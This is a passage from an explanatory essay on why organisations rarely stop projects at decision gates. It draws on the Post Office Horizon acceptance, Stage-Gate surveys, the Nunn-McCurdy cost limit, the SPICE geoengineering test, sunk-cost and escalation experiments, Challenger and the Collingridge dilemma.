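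The Post Office accepted Horizon on 24 September, although none of the three faults had been fully resolved. Fujitsu promised to use "reasonable endeavours" to fix them. POCL and ICL Pathway's *The Second Supplemental Agreement* (1999) allowed the Post Office to suspend the rollout if Fujitsu missed certain targets. In return for this right to postpone the next stage, the Post Office gave up the prospect of cancelling the system if it failed again.

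It used that right in late November, partly because of fault 376. By January, Fujitsu was reporting discrepancies in 0.06% of cash accounts, a tenth of the maximum allowed by the target and equivalent to about 11 a week across the whole network. The Post Office agreed on 19 January 2000 not to extend the suspension, and large-scale installation resumed five days later. In March it confirmed that the condition for closing fault 376 had been met.

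The pause brought the measured error rate down, but the measure was too narrow to catch every kind of error. Fujitsu had added a control that checked whether the transactions recorded at the counter matched the data in the Post Office's central systems. This could catch records that went missing on the way, but not a sale that the software recorded wrongly at the counter, because the same wrong figure would appear in both sets of records. The control also did not necessarily fix the causes of errors. Cash imbalances continued during 2000, although it is unclear whether fault 376 caused them.

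Fujitsu knew more than the Post Office about how bad the software was. In 1998, an internal team found serious deficiencies in the design and code of the part that handled sales and accounts, and some senior staff thought the cash account needed rewriting from scratch. According to the Post Office, Fujitsu never told it about this work and refused it access to detailed designs. Folkes testified that the information would have tipped the balance towards abandoning the project. That is plausible, but he was speaking more than twenty years later, and the same submission warns that people's memories of their past beliefs tend to shift towards what they believe now.

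The Post Office knew about fault 376 and had itself rated it as high, so it can't fully plead ignorance. In its submission, the Post Office admits that it should have listened to its own experts, including Folkes, who wrote a critical paper in February 2000. At the inquiry, a questioner suggested to David Miller, who had run the Horizon programme for the Post Office, that subpostmasters later suffered many of the difficulties he had seen in testing. Miller said he bitterly regretted what had happened but became aware of the problem only during a High Court trial in 2018 and 2019, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999*.

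Over the next fifteen years or so, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Many others lost their savings or their businesses. By the autumn of 2025, compensation for 9,100 people had passed £1.2 billion, according to Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*.

The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report, on the harm to victims and their compensation, in July 2025. He found that Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, but that the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (The Independent). In July 2026, the volumes on the system's early years were still months from publication (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*), so the inquiry may still disagree with the Post Office's view of the acceptance decision.

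### What made it possible to stop

| Case | Older method | Who paid, or would have paid, for stopping | Who judged the system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Ordinary taxis, private cars and Waymo | GM | A state regulator, partly using the company's evidence | Reversal and product halt |
| Waymo on freeways | Surface streets | Waymo | The same regulator | A two-month delay, then a ban with no end date |
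| Irish voting machines | Paper ballots, still in use in most places | Taxpayers | An independent commission | Local halt |
| Dutch voting machines | Paper ballots, mostly out of use | Municipalities and the national government | An official laboratory, then campaigners and an independent commission | Reversal and local halt |
| Horizon | Branch accounts without Horizon, still normal in most branches | The Post Office and Fujitsu | The Post Office and Fujitsu | A delay, then a pass with conditions |

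In September 1999, most branches had not yet switched to Horizon, so the Post Office was in a better position to turn back than the Netherlands was in 2007. Whether an older method was available therefore can't explain why Horizon went ahead. Turning back became harder later, as more branches came to depend on the system.

Whether the decision-makers stood to lose by stopping explains more. The Post Office and Fujitsu decided whether to accept Horizon, and rejecting it would have lost the Post Office years of work and Fujitsu its payments. Subpostmasters, who bore much of the harm from continuing, had no vote at the workshops. The Irish government had also spent the money and promised the machines, but it left the judgement to a commission that lost nothing by advising against them. In California, GM and Waymo had a great deal to lose, but they didn't make the decision.

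With so few cases, all of them well known, it is impossible to separate the effect of an independent evaluator from everything else that differed. The Dutch machines also show that independence is not enough. The laboratory that tested them did not make them, but its tests barely considered deliberate tampering.

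## Do organisations stop their own projects at their own gates?

Like the Post Office with Horizon, most organisations judge their own projects. The managers at the review usually want the project approved, because they proposed it or work with the people who did. Organisations do stop some of their projects, but often outside the scheduled gate. In one survey, gate meetings at about half of the companies didn't produce decisions at all. The Pentagon has ended several famous weapons programmes through its budget. In Britain, a research funder's gate delayed a climate experiment, and the researchers then cancelled it themselves.

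### How Stage-Gate works

The best-known method for internal gates is Stage-Gate, which Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, developed in the 1980s for companies making new products. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (Cooper and Zhao, 2026) reports that many firms at the time had too many projects competing for the same money and no clear criteria for choosing between them. Cooper has a commercial interest in the method, since he co-founded and used to run Stage-Gate International.

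The full version, for major projects, has five stages with a gate before each: scoping the idea, building a business case, developing the product, testing it and launching it. The first two stages are cheap, so the gate before development matters a great deal. Small improvements to existing products can use a three-stage version.

At each gate, the team presents an agreed set of results to managers called gatekeepers, who should control the people and money that the next stage needs. Junior managers can screen new ideas, while the heads of the business decide on development and launch. Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, list five possible decisions:

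- **Go** releases the resources for the next stage.
- **Conditional go** does the same, provided that the team completes certain actions or certain events occur.
- **Hold** makes a good project wait for better timing or for resources that other projects are using.
- **Recycle** sends the team back to supply missing or substandard work.
- **Kill** ends the project.

Of the five gate decisions, only a kill is meant to halt the product. The other four don't end the project, and a hold or a recycle is a delay if the project later passes.

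In an article for the website Innovation Management, Cooper recommends that each gatekeeper score the project on a short list of criteria, and that the group then view the scores on a screen and debate the differences. In his example, a project needs 65 points out of 100 to pass. He reports that the better scoring models have predicted success or failure with up to 83% accuracy before development starts. That figure is less impressive given an estimate he also cites, that only one in four projects entering development succeeds, because predicting failure every time would then be right 75% of the time.

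He also recommends tracking a "productivity index", which ignores money already spent and divides the project's expected value by the days of work left. A project expected to be worth $10 million that needs 1,000 days of work has an index of $10,000 a day. Suppose that halfway through, poor customer feedback cuts the expected value to $6 million. With 500 days left, the index is now $12,000, so the project looks better than it did when managers approved it. Cooper therefore recommends comparing the index with its original forecast for that point, here $20,000, and calling an emergency gate meeting if it falls short. Even so, stopping a project at a late gate rarely saves much.

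These criteria all concern whether the company is making a good investment. A gatekeeper could apply them perfectly and still approve a profitable product that harms other people, if the company didn't expect to pay for the harm.

### What surveys of companies have found

Cooper and Edgett surveyed 211 businesses in 2011, with median sales of $1 billion. Nearly three-quarters had a formal process for new products, but only 44.9% used it heavily. In about half of the businesses, gatekeepers often missed or cancelled meetings. Only 37.3% of respondents said gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions. In about half of the businesses, gate meetings served as updates and ended without a decision.

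The sample probably makes gates look better than they are. Cooper and Edgett recruited from a benchmarking organisation's members who were interested in product innovation and from their own institute's mailing list, so the respondents were likely to take gates more seriously than most firms do. But Edgett was running Stage-Gate International at the time, and consultants who repair weak gates may benefit from finding many of them.

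Cooper and Edgett also compared the best performers, 12.9% of the sample, with the worst. Of the best, 85% used written go/kill criteria, compared with a quarter of the worst. This is weak evidence that the criteria cause success, because respondents rated their own company's performance. A manager who is happy at work may give favourable ratings to both the company's results and its gate meetings.

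The survey covered whether meetings reached decisions but not how many projects they killed. Cooper writes that managers rarely use the kill option and that, in many firms he has studied, nobody ever intended to stop a project once it was under way. The University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 4*, which draws on a survey of 105 business units, also describes businesses where gates are mostly progress reviews and projects rarely end early. *Make milestones matter with 'decision gates'*, by the McKinsey consultants Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017), also says that traditional gates rarely delay or halt funding, but it gives no figures.

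Researchers with no stake in Stage-Gate have counted abandoned projects, but without recording whether they were abandoned at a gate. In *Resource Allocation Flexibility for Innovation Performance*, Klingebiel and Rammer studied 1,495 German firms developing new products. Between 2006 and 2008, 40% of them discontinued at least one project. Larger firms were more likely to do so, probably because they had more projects.

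*Open Innovation Deficiency* (Van Criekingen, Freel and Czarnitzki, 2021) measured the share of projects that firms abandoned, using 999 survey responses from firms in Flanders, in northern Belgium, for 2010 to 2014. On average, a firm abandoned 11% of its projects during a three-year period and finished 55%, while the rest were still going. So roughly one in six of the projects that ended (11 out of 66) was abandoned.

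The Flemish figure is a share of projects and the German figure is a share of firms, but they can be roughly compared. The median Flemish firm had ten projects. If each project had an independent 11% chance of being abandoned, such a firm would have a 69% chance of abandoning at least one. Only 40% of the German firms did. Either the German firms had fewer projects, or abandonment is concentrated in some firms while others finish nearly everything they start.

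Flemish firms with a public subsidy had a project abandonment rate about 3 percentage points lower than similar firms without one. Van Criekingen and colleagues suggest that subsidised firms manage restricted funds more carefully, or that better firms win the subsidies. Another possibility is that firms find it easier to persist with a project when someone else is paying.

Other estimates of failure are much higher. *Pulling the Plug?*, a study of why firms terminate projects, estimates that one in five innovation projects reaches the market. This is hard to reconcile with an 11% abandonment rate unless the two figures are measured from different starting points, such as the first idea and the first serious funding.

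### Why bad news may not stop a project

*Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) is the closest study of how projects get through internal gates. It examined Sony Ericsson, a former maker of mobile phones, and found that early in a project there was too much uncertainty for anyone to prove a business case wrong. Better information arrived later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the product and were less inclined to update the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the project appeared less likely to stop, apparently because the bad news drew more attention to it from the rest of the organisation.

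That last result is surprising, and Klingebiel and Esser studied only two companies, but they found the same patterns in data from the second. The result is also plausible, because senior managers who hear that a product is in trouble may send help, which gives them another reason to want it to succeed. Laboratory experiments on commitment to failing projects have found similar behaviour.

Some firms seem to organise themselves against this tendency. Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, compared firms that drop projects during development with firms that don't. The firms that drop projects tend to release money in steps, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward staff for abandoning projects efficiently. They also run more projects, so they can move people and money from a cancelled project to another. The comparison can't show which of these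 features, if any, makes firms more willing to stop projects.

Cooper's main remedy relies on the same competition for resources. Cooper (2008), in *Perspective*, had already called for "gates with teeth", and his later article explains what this means in practice. Gatekeepers who approve a project must assign named people to it at the same meeting. An approval without staff is a "hollow Go", and managers can give as many of those as they like. When approval takes people whom other projects need, someone at the meeting has a reason to object.

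He illustrates the idea with a company whose 16 projects needed the equivalent of 60.7 full-time staff when only 26 were available. After ranking the projects, managers kept six and put ten on hold. On paper, those ten were only delayed, though some may never have restarted.

### Stage-Gate's inventor changes the default

It is unclear whether the spread of formal gates has made companies better at choosing products. Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues report five surveys by an association of product developers in *Best practices in new product development and innovation*. The share of firms with a formal process rose from 54.5% in 1990 to 68.2% in 2012, while the share of new products that firms considered successful rose only from 58% to 61%, and was 59.6% in 2021. The samples changed a good deal over the years, and firms may have attempted harder products as they improved, so the nearly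 flat success rate doesn't prove that gates are useless.

Citing the 2021 survey, Cooper and Zhao give a lower success rate of 30% for projects approved for development. Both figures could be right if about half of the approved projects never reach the market, since 59.6% of the remaining half is about 30% of all approved projects. That would mean companies stop far more projects than the Flemish survey suggests, but it wouldn't show that they stop them at gates.

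In *Stage-Gate®* (February 2026), Cooper called the method a proven system for turning a company's best ideas into profitable products. By August, he and Zhao had conceded that "all this gating rigor has not delivered consistently better decisions and results". They now want gatekeepers to give each project a conditional go unless there is a good reason not to, and to let the team learn from tests with customers. They argue that people are bad at predicting which products will succeed, and that AI has made it quick and cheap to build a prototype and find out.

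They recognise the danger of a "perpetual-go machine", in which a project keeps advancing because nobody reconsiders it. Their solution is a dashboard that shows the project's value and prospects every day, so that managers can call a review as soon as the figures get worse. But they couldn't find an existing product of this kind for new-product development.

The new default makes sense when a mistake loses the company a prototype and a few weeks, but less sense when it harms customers. Cooper and Zhao describe markets as "customer laboratories", a description that roughly fits the situation of the subpostmasters who used Horizon.

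### The Pentagon's cost limit

American weapons programmes traditionally pass through three main gates. Milestone A lets a programme start maturing its technology, Milestone B lets it begin full engineering development, and Milestone C lets it begin production. The official who decides works for the Pentagon or for the branch of the armed forces that asked for the weapon.

In 1982 Congress added a check based on cost instead of the stage of development. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, the military must notify Congress if a programme's cost per unit rises at least 15% above the current approved estimate or 30% above the original one. The breach is "critical" if the rise reaches 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original. Congress added the comparison with the original estimate in 2006 because a programme could previously avoid a breach by getting a higher estimate approved.

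Since 2009, the law has presumed that a programme in critical breach will be cancelled, which is unusual for a project already under way. To save it, the defence secretary must certify that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that managers can control costs, and that the programme matters more than others whose funding will be cut to pay for it.

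A breach can occur without overspending. Suppose developing an aircraft costs $10 billion and building each one costs $100 million, as planned. If the Air Force buys 100, the unit cost is $200 million, including a share of the development. If it buys only 50, the unit cost rises to $300 million, and that 50% increase is a critical breach.

GAO counted 74 breaches, 39 of them critical, in 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009. Very few led directly to a cancellation. The Pentagon declined to certify a Navy missile defence system in 2001 and an Army scout helicopter in 2008, and both programmes ended. Most of these breaches came before the 2009 change introduced a presumption of cancellation, so they can't show whether that presumption has made a difference.

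The Sentinel nuclear missile is a prominent test of the newer rule. The Air Force wants it to replace the Minuteman III missiles that have stood in American silos since the 1970s. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach. By July the Pentagon expected the programme to cost about $141 billion, 81% more than its 2020 estimate, but still certified the programme to continue. Much of the increase came from the silos, launch centres and communications rather than the missile.

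The review still led the Pentagon to withdraw its 2020 Milestone B approval and order the Air Force to restructure the programme, which officials expected to delay it by several years. Sentinel therefore had to go back through a gate it had already passed because of the cost limit. But officials who regard land-based missiles as an essential part of the nuclear deterrent were never likely to certify that the missiles were not essential.

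Several of the best-known cancellations came through budget decisions instead. The Army ended its Comanche helicopter programme in 2004, after two decades and about $7 billion, and moved the money to other aircraft. In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled a new presidential helicopter in his plans for the next budget. That programme was already in critical breach, so the cost limit may have contributed to the decision. The Army dropped another scout helicopter in February 2024, after spending about $2 billion, to invest more in drones and other aircraft.

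These cases are famous, and milestone reviews may have ended some lesser-known programmes. But the famous cases fit Cooper's advice about staff. The people who cancelled these aircraft wanted to buy something else, while an official at a milestone review considers one programme at a time.

### SPICE: a funder's gate before an outdoor test

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a British research project on cooling the planet with reflective particles. It began in 2010 with about £1.6 million from public research councils. Most of the work was done in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned an outdoor test for October 2011. A balloon over a disused airfield in Norfolk would hold up a one-kilometre hose, and a pump would spray a small amount of water from the top. The test would have shown how the equipment behaved in the wind, without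 releasing any reflective particles.

The lead funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, put a gate before the test and asked an independent panel to judge whether the team had met five criteria:

1. It had identified the risks, and they were manageable and acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had a clear plan for explaining the nature and purpose of the project.
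4. It had described possible future uses and their effects, and had a way to keep them under review.
5. It had a way to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel met in June 2011 and was broadly satisfied about safety and regulation, but wanted more work on communication, future uses and public views. After the team announced the test, campaign groups called in September for it to be cancelled. At the end of that month, the funder postponed the test so that the team could do the extra work.

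In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, announced that the team had cancelled the test. His two main reasons were the lack of agreed rules for experiments of this kind and a patent application for the delivery technology, which two people involved with the project had submitted before it began. One of the two had also advised at the workshop where the project took shape, which raised questions about a conflict of interest. None of the five criteria covered patents. The laboratory and computer work continued.

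The gate delayed the test, and the team then chose to halt it. Even so, this gate did more than most company gates seem to. The funder had paid for the project and presumably wanted it to succeed, but it gave the assessment to people who didn't need the test to happen. The assessment also covered more than physical danger. Spraying water over an airfield is fairly harmless, so a panel that looked only at safety would probably have let the test go ahead. The team also lost little by stopping, since it gave up one experiment and kept the rest of its grant.

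Outdoor research on cooling the climate still received public funding after SPICE. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, announced about £57 million for 21 projects. Most involve no outdoor experiments, but some would try to thicken Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it or to brighten clouds with sea spray. Another would send tiny samples of mineral dust into the stratosphere by balloon and bring them back without releasing any. The agency requires an environmental assessment and local consultation before an outdoor experiment can begin.

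A research funder's gate can only stop work that the funder pays for, so private companies that raise their own money don't need its permission. Make Sunsets, a small American firm, has released sulphur dioxide from balloons and sold "cooling credits" to pay for it. The Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities in April 2025. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million later that year and planned outdoor tests for 2026.

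### When the gatekeeper wants the project

Gatekeepers who want a project can still use a gate to improve or delay it, as Sentinel's restructuring and SPICE's postponement show. They seem to stop a project for good only when something else competes with it. A company with 16 projects and staff for six has to turn some down, because every approval takes people away from another team. The Army could give up the Comanche because it wanted other aircraft more.

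Competition for resources puts the least pressure on an organisation's most important project, because there is nothing its leaders would rather spend the money on. Sentinel is in that position, and an AI company's next leading model probably is too. Such competition also does nothing to protect outsiders, because it removes projects that are worth less to the organisation than the alternatives, and these may not be the projects most dangerous to everyone else. To catch the dangerous ones, the organisation has to give part of the decision to someone who would be content to see the project stop, as the funder did with SPICE.

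## Why do gates go unused?

A gate that stops almost nothing may still be working, because weak candidates drop out earlier or come back with their faults repaired. But a gatekeeper who can't or won't refuse would produce much the same record. One general reason gatekeepers approve too much is that the evidence against a project often arrives late, when finishing it costs little. Even a rational gatekeeper may then approve something that nobody should have started. Attachment to past decisions, gradual drift and pressure from rivals make refusals rarer still.

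### Telling a good record from a weak gate

The most useful evidence is what happens to bad cases that reach the gate. In the study by Sacks and colleagues, the FDA approved none of the 11 drugs that had more deaths than the comparison treatment. The Post Office, by contrast, accepted Horizon with serious faults unresolved. In a period with no bad cases, both organizations would have approved everything.

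Resubmissions also help, because an observer can check whether the product or the evidence has changed since the refusal. At Byron, the evidence had changed. A change may not be enough, as with Waymo's software fix for construction zones.

If bad cases are rare, someone can plant one to test the gate. Airport security testers, for example, carry imitation weapons through checkpoints. The Dutch campaigners did something similar when they showed they could rig a type of voting machine that had passed its official tests.

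Relaxing a gate can also show whether fear of refusal was keeping bad candidates away. If it was, more of them should turn up afterward. If the candidates stay as good as before, the old gate probably deterred few bad ones.

### Why a late gate can rightly approve a bad project

Sunk cost is money that nobody can recover whatever happens next. Remaining cost is what it will still take to finish. Someone who looks only at the consequences of the present decision ignores sunk cost and continues when

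benefit − expected harm > remaining cost.

Suppose a project costs 100 in total, will bring a benefit of 120 and has an expected harm of 60. Finishing it is worth 60 minus the remaining cost. The table shows the rule applied at four points, with the same evidence each time.

| Spent so far | Remaining cost | Right decision | Expected harm needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Don't start | More than 20 |
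| 10 | 90 | Stop | More than 30 |
| 40 | 60 | Either | More than 60 |
| 90 | 10 | Continue | More than 110 |

Completing the project loses 40, since it costs 100 and is worth 60. Abandoning it after spending 90 would lose 90, so the gatekeeper at that point is right to approve it, even though starting it was a mistake.

The calculation changes if the company can recover some of the money. Suppose it has spent 90 and could sell its half-built equipment for 55. Stopping would bring in 55 and continuing would bring in 50 (60 − 10), so stopping would be slightly better. Staff and computers that can move to another project also make stopping more attractive.

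The company also has less reason to stop if others bear most of the harm. If it expects to pay for only a quarter, it counts 15 of the 60 in harm, and finishing is worth 105 to it. That is more than the whole cost of 100, so the company will start the project and, unless the evidence changes, have no reason to stop.

Developers who understand that money already spent can make a project harder to stop have an incentive to spend quickly. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes an American nuclear executive who said in 1981 that the trick was to start building plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

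Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, which is only half right. Money already spent on a plant is not in itself a reason to finish it, but the steel and concrete already in place make finishing cheaper. The executive's real mistake was to assume that everyone who could stop a plant would care about its owner's costs. The governments that blocked finished reactors at Shoreham and Kalkar did not care about those costs.

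### Attachment to money already spent

People also continue projects when the expected costs outweigh the benefits. In 1981, two American senators defended an unfinished canal, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, by arguing that cancelling it would waste the money already invested. Arkes and Blumer ran experiments to find out how common this reasoning is.

In the best-known experiment, students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The company had spent 90% of its $10 million budget when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last $1 million on finishing the plane. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing on such a plane and had $1 million of research money left. Only 10 of them (17%) chose to spend it on starting one.

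The second group might have thought that a $1 million plane would be no good. Arkes and Blumer therefore asked more students about starting a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But that version also raises the remaining cost from $1 million to $10 million, and even someone who ignored sunk costs would be less willing to pay ten times as much. Neither comparison fully separates attachment to past spending from sensible concern about the remaining cost.

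Their theatre experiment is cleaner because the buyers differed only in what they had paid. They randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with about 3.3 in both discount groups. The difference had disappeared by the second half of the season. Past spending seems to have affected attendance for some months, though there were only 54 buyers and the statistical evidence was modest.

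Arkes and Blumer think people continue mainly because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted money. They also found that students who imagined having spent the money rated the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% for those who had spent nothing. If a gate relies on the project team's forecasts, past spending may therefore have inflated them.

### Staw's experiment on responsibility

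In 1976 Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, tested whether people invest more in a failing course of action when they chose it themselves. Schmidt (1996) describes the design in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*. Business students played an executive at an imaginary company with a consumer products division and an industrial products division. They gave $10 million of research money to one division and justified the choice in writing. They then read that five years had passed and that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

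Other students made only the second decision. They read that their predecessor had made the first one and then died of a heart attack. The company had spent the same money and got the same results in both versions, so the remaining cost could not explain any difference between the two groups.

Staw found that people gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Schmidt reports effects of 0.25 to 0.30 for responsibility and for results separately, on a scale where 0.10 is small and 0.25 is medium. The extra effect of combining responsibility with bad results, the finding that made Staw's study famous, was only about 0.15.

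Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, recreated a situation where people were responsible for a failing choice, and saw no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used a Polish translation of Staw's text with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, and who had chosen it made no detectable difference. The researchers left out the written justification, which may have helped commit Staw's students to their choice. They also removed careless participants based on response time instead of attention checks.

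Other results are more favourable to Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, by Martens and Orzen (2021), used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the first investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support for him. Responsibility probably does make people persist sometimes, but the effect is less dependable than its fame suggests.

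Schmidt's own experiment is closer to a real gate. He asked 285 business people on part-time management courses to decide three times whether to continue with an imaginary product. Everyone saw the same forecasts, which got worse each time, while the cost of a stage rose from $500,000 to $12 million. Willingness to continue generally fell as the news worsened. But people were more committed if they had started the project themselves or if the product was highly innovative, and neither effect faded from one stage to the next. It made no difference whether the bad news came from a more credible source.

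Staw and a colleague later recommended that organisations give the later decisions to someone who did not make the first one. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. However, a new decision-maker faces the same low remaining cost, which still favours continuing.

### Small steps that add up

A gatekeeper who compares each step only with the one before can approve a large change as a series of small ones. Suppose the rule allows each version of a product to be up to 10% riskier than the last. After twenty steps, the risk can reach 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times the original, even though every version complied with the rule.

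A limit based on the starting point would prevent this. If the rule also capped risk at 1.5 times the original level, the fifth step would exceed that cap (1.1⁵ is about 1.61). Congress added such a limit to the Nunn-McCurdy law in 2006.

Drift is harder to notice when nothing goes wrong, because each success looks like evidence that the last increase was safe. Challenger exploded on the 25th space shuttle launch, after 24 flights without such a disaster. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, 24 successes rule out only risks of about 12% or more per flight.

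### Challenger

Two rocket boosters helped lift the space shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster in sections and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber rings called O-rings. On 28 January 1986, one pair failed in cold weather. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

NASA held a teleconference about the cold the evening before the Challenger launch. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, 34 people took part from three places, and the forecast overnight low was −5.5°C. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, but their managers then decided without them to approve the launch.

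According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster and much of the press concluded that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly overridden the engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this in a 1996 book, arguing that NASA had followed its own rules and had gradually come to treat a fault as normal.

Engineers had seen damage to O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, they looked for the cause and tried to fix it, partly with a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The engineers also had a respectable technical argument that the second ring in each joint could hold if the first failed. Meiksins (1997) notes in *Review of The Challenger Launch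 Decision* that they kept accepting the risk even after finding damage to some of the second rings. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

A launch is supposed to go ahead only if someone has shown that it is safe to fly. By the night of the teleconference, NASA had already accepted a finding that the O-rings were safe enough, so the engineers had to show that launching was unsafe. They suspected that cold made the seals worse but had no clear data to prove it. The gate's formal default had not changed, but in practice uncertainty now counted in favour of launching. At Byron and in Ireland, the same kind of uncertainty was enough for a refusal.

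Meiksins, also a sociologist, finds most of Vaughan's account persuasive but doubts that she has ruled out misconduct. Her argument often rests on people having followed the decision rules, but they could have done so while hiding what they knew. He also thinks she had limited access to events inside Thiokol. Its engineers took the extremely unusual step of advising against a launch when they lacked firm data, which suggests that they may have been worried for longer than the documents show. Thiokol raised the problem only after NASA asked, and NASA reacted aggressively, so the contractor may simply have been afraid to upset its customer.

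These explanations call for different remedies. If the managers had lost sight of how much risk they had accepted, a fixed limit on O-ring damage would have helped. If people were worried but afraid to speak, they needed protection from their customer and their own managers. We also can't tell from this case how often normalised faults lead to disaster, because engineers accept small departures from a design all the time and researchers rarely study the ones that turn out to be harmless.

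### When the evidence comes too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many other things depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

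The cost rule shows why the dilemma can defeat a gate. Suppose another project costs 100, brings a benefit of 120, and has a 10% chance of doing harm worth 100 and otherwise does none. The expected harm is 10, so finishing is worth 110. That is more than the 100 it costs, so starting makes sense.

Suppose a test can reveal whether the harm is real, and a bad result means the finished project would be worth only 20 (120 − 100). If the result arrives after 10 has been spent, finishing costs another 90, so the gatekeeper should stop. If it arrives after 90 has been spent, finishing costs only another 10, so the gatekeeper should continue, even though the harm was a remote possibility at the start and is now certain.

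Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can still correct after they learn more. Dutch voting machines turned out to be correctable, but Horizon did not.

The dilemma is only a tendency, since some harms are foreseeable, such as the difficulty of evacuating Long Island. Others show up in a large trial before the rollout, as the effects of GM crops on British wildlife did. But such trials work best for harms that show up within a few years on a few dozen fields, and are less useful for harms that appear only once a technology is in wide use.

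### Pressure from rivals

A company that believes its product is harmful may still see little point in stopping if a rival will sell something similar. The first project had a benefit of 120, an expected harm of 60 and 90 left to spend. Suppose that if this company stops, there is an 80% chance that a rival will launch an equivalent product and cause the same harm. Stopping then prevents only 12 of the expected harm (20% of 60). The company values continuing at 120 − 12 = 108, which is more than the 90 left to spend, so it continues.

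This argument is flawed when a company presents it as concern for the public. If the rival would cause 80% of the harm anyway, it would also provide 80% of the benefit. The company would then add only 24 of benefit and 12 of harm for a remaining cost of 90, so it should stop. The argument works only if the company counts its own revenue in full. The company may still be sincere, for instance if it believes its version would be safer than the rival's, but that claim needs its own evidence.

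This pressure is weaker when every competitor must pass the same gate than when a company sets its own. If the FDA rejects a company's drug, the company doesn't lose the American market to a rival with the same unproven drug, because the rival needs approval too.

### Rewriting the criteria

An organisation can also avoid a refusal by changing what counts as a pass. The Post Office and Fujitsu loosened the criteria for accepting Horizon during its live trial, and the NRC dropped the rule that had given Suffolk County a veto over Shoreham. OpenAI has revised its safety framework too.

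People can have good reasons to revise a criterion. They may learn from early cases that it measures the wrong thing, and the NRC had a reasonable argument that a county should not hold a veto over a federal licence. A change is more suspicious when it helps a product already under review, since whoever makes it can see how the decision will go. Clinical trials avoid this problem by fixing the stopping boundary before anyone sees the results. Someone who wants to change a criterion later could at least say whether they would still want the change if it made their own product fail.

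Repeated revisions can also cause a limit to drift. If an organisation raises its limit by 10% whenever a product is about to exceed it, the limit will never stop a product, even though it will look like a firm rule at any given moment.

### Could any result change the decision?

A gate has decision value if at least one realistic result would change what the gatekeeper does. Otherwise the evidence can't affect the outcome, however carefully people collect it. In the example with a 10% chance of harm, a perfectly accurate test after 10 has been spent would save 70 if it found the harm, because the company would avoid spending 90 to gain 20. The test is therefore worth 7 on average (10% of 70), so it is worth running if it costs less than that, including the cost of waiting. After 90 has been spent, the same test is worth nothing, because the gatekeeper would continue whatever it found.

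A gatekeeper can therefore check a gate before the evidence arrives by listing the results the test could produce, writing down what they would do after each one, and estimating how likely each is. The gate has no decision value if every result leads to the same decision, and almost none if only a very unlikely result would change it.

Under the cost rule, stopping is right only if the expected harm exceeds the benefit minus the remaining cost. As a rough example, if the benefit is 120 and 10 is left to spend, the expected harm must exceed 110. If the worst harm the test could show is 100, it is clear before the test that the project will pass.

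The stopping boundary in a clinical trial does well on this check because the board knows beforehand how many deaths would lead it to recommend stopping. The Pentagon's review of the Sentinel missile does badly as a way of stopping the programme, because the Pentagon was never likely to refuse to certify it. But the review led to a restructuring, so the list of possible decisions should include conditions and delays. India's moratorium on GM aubergines fails the check because no particular result would oblige anyone to approve the crop.

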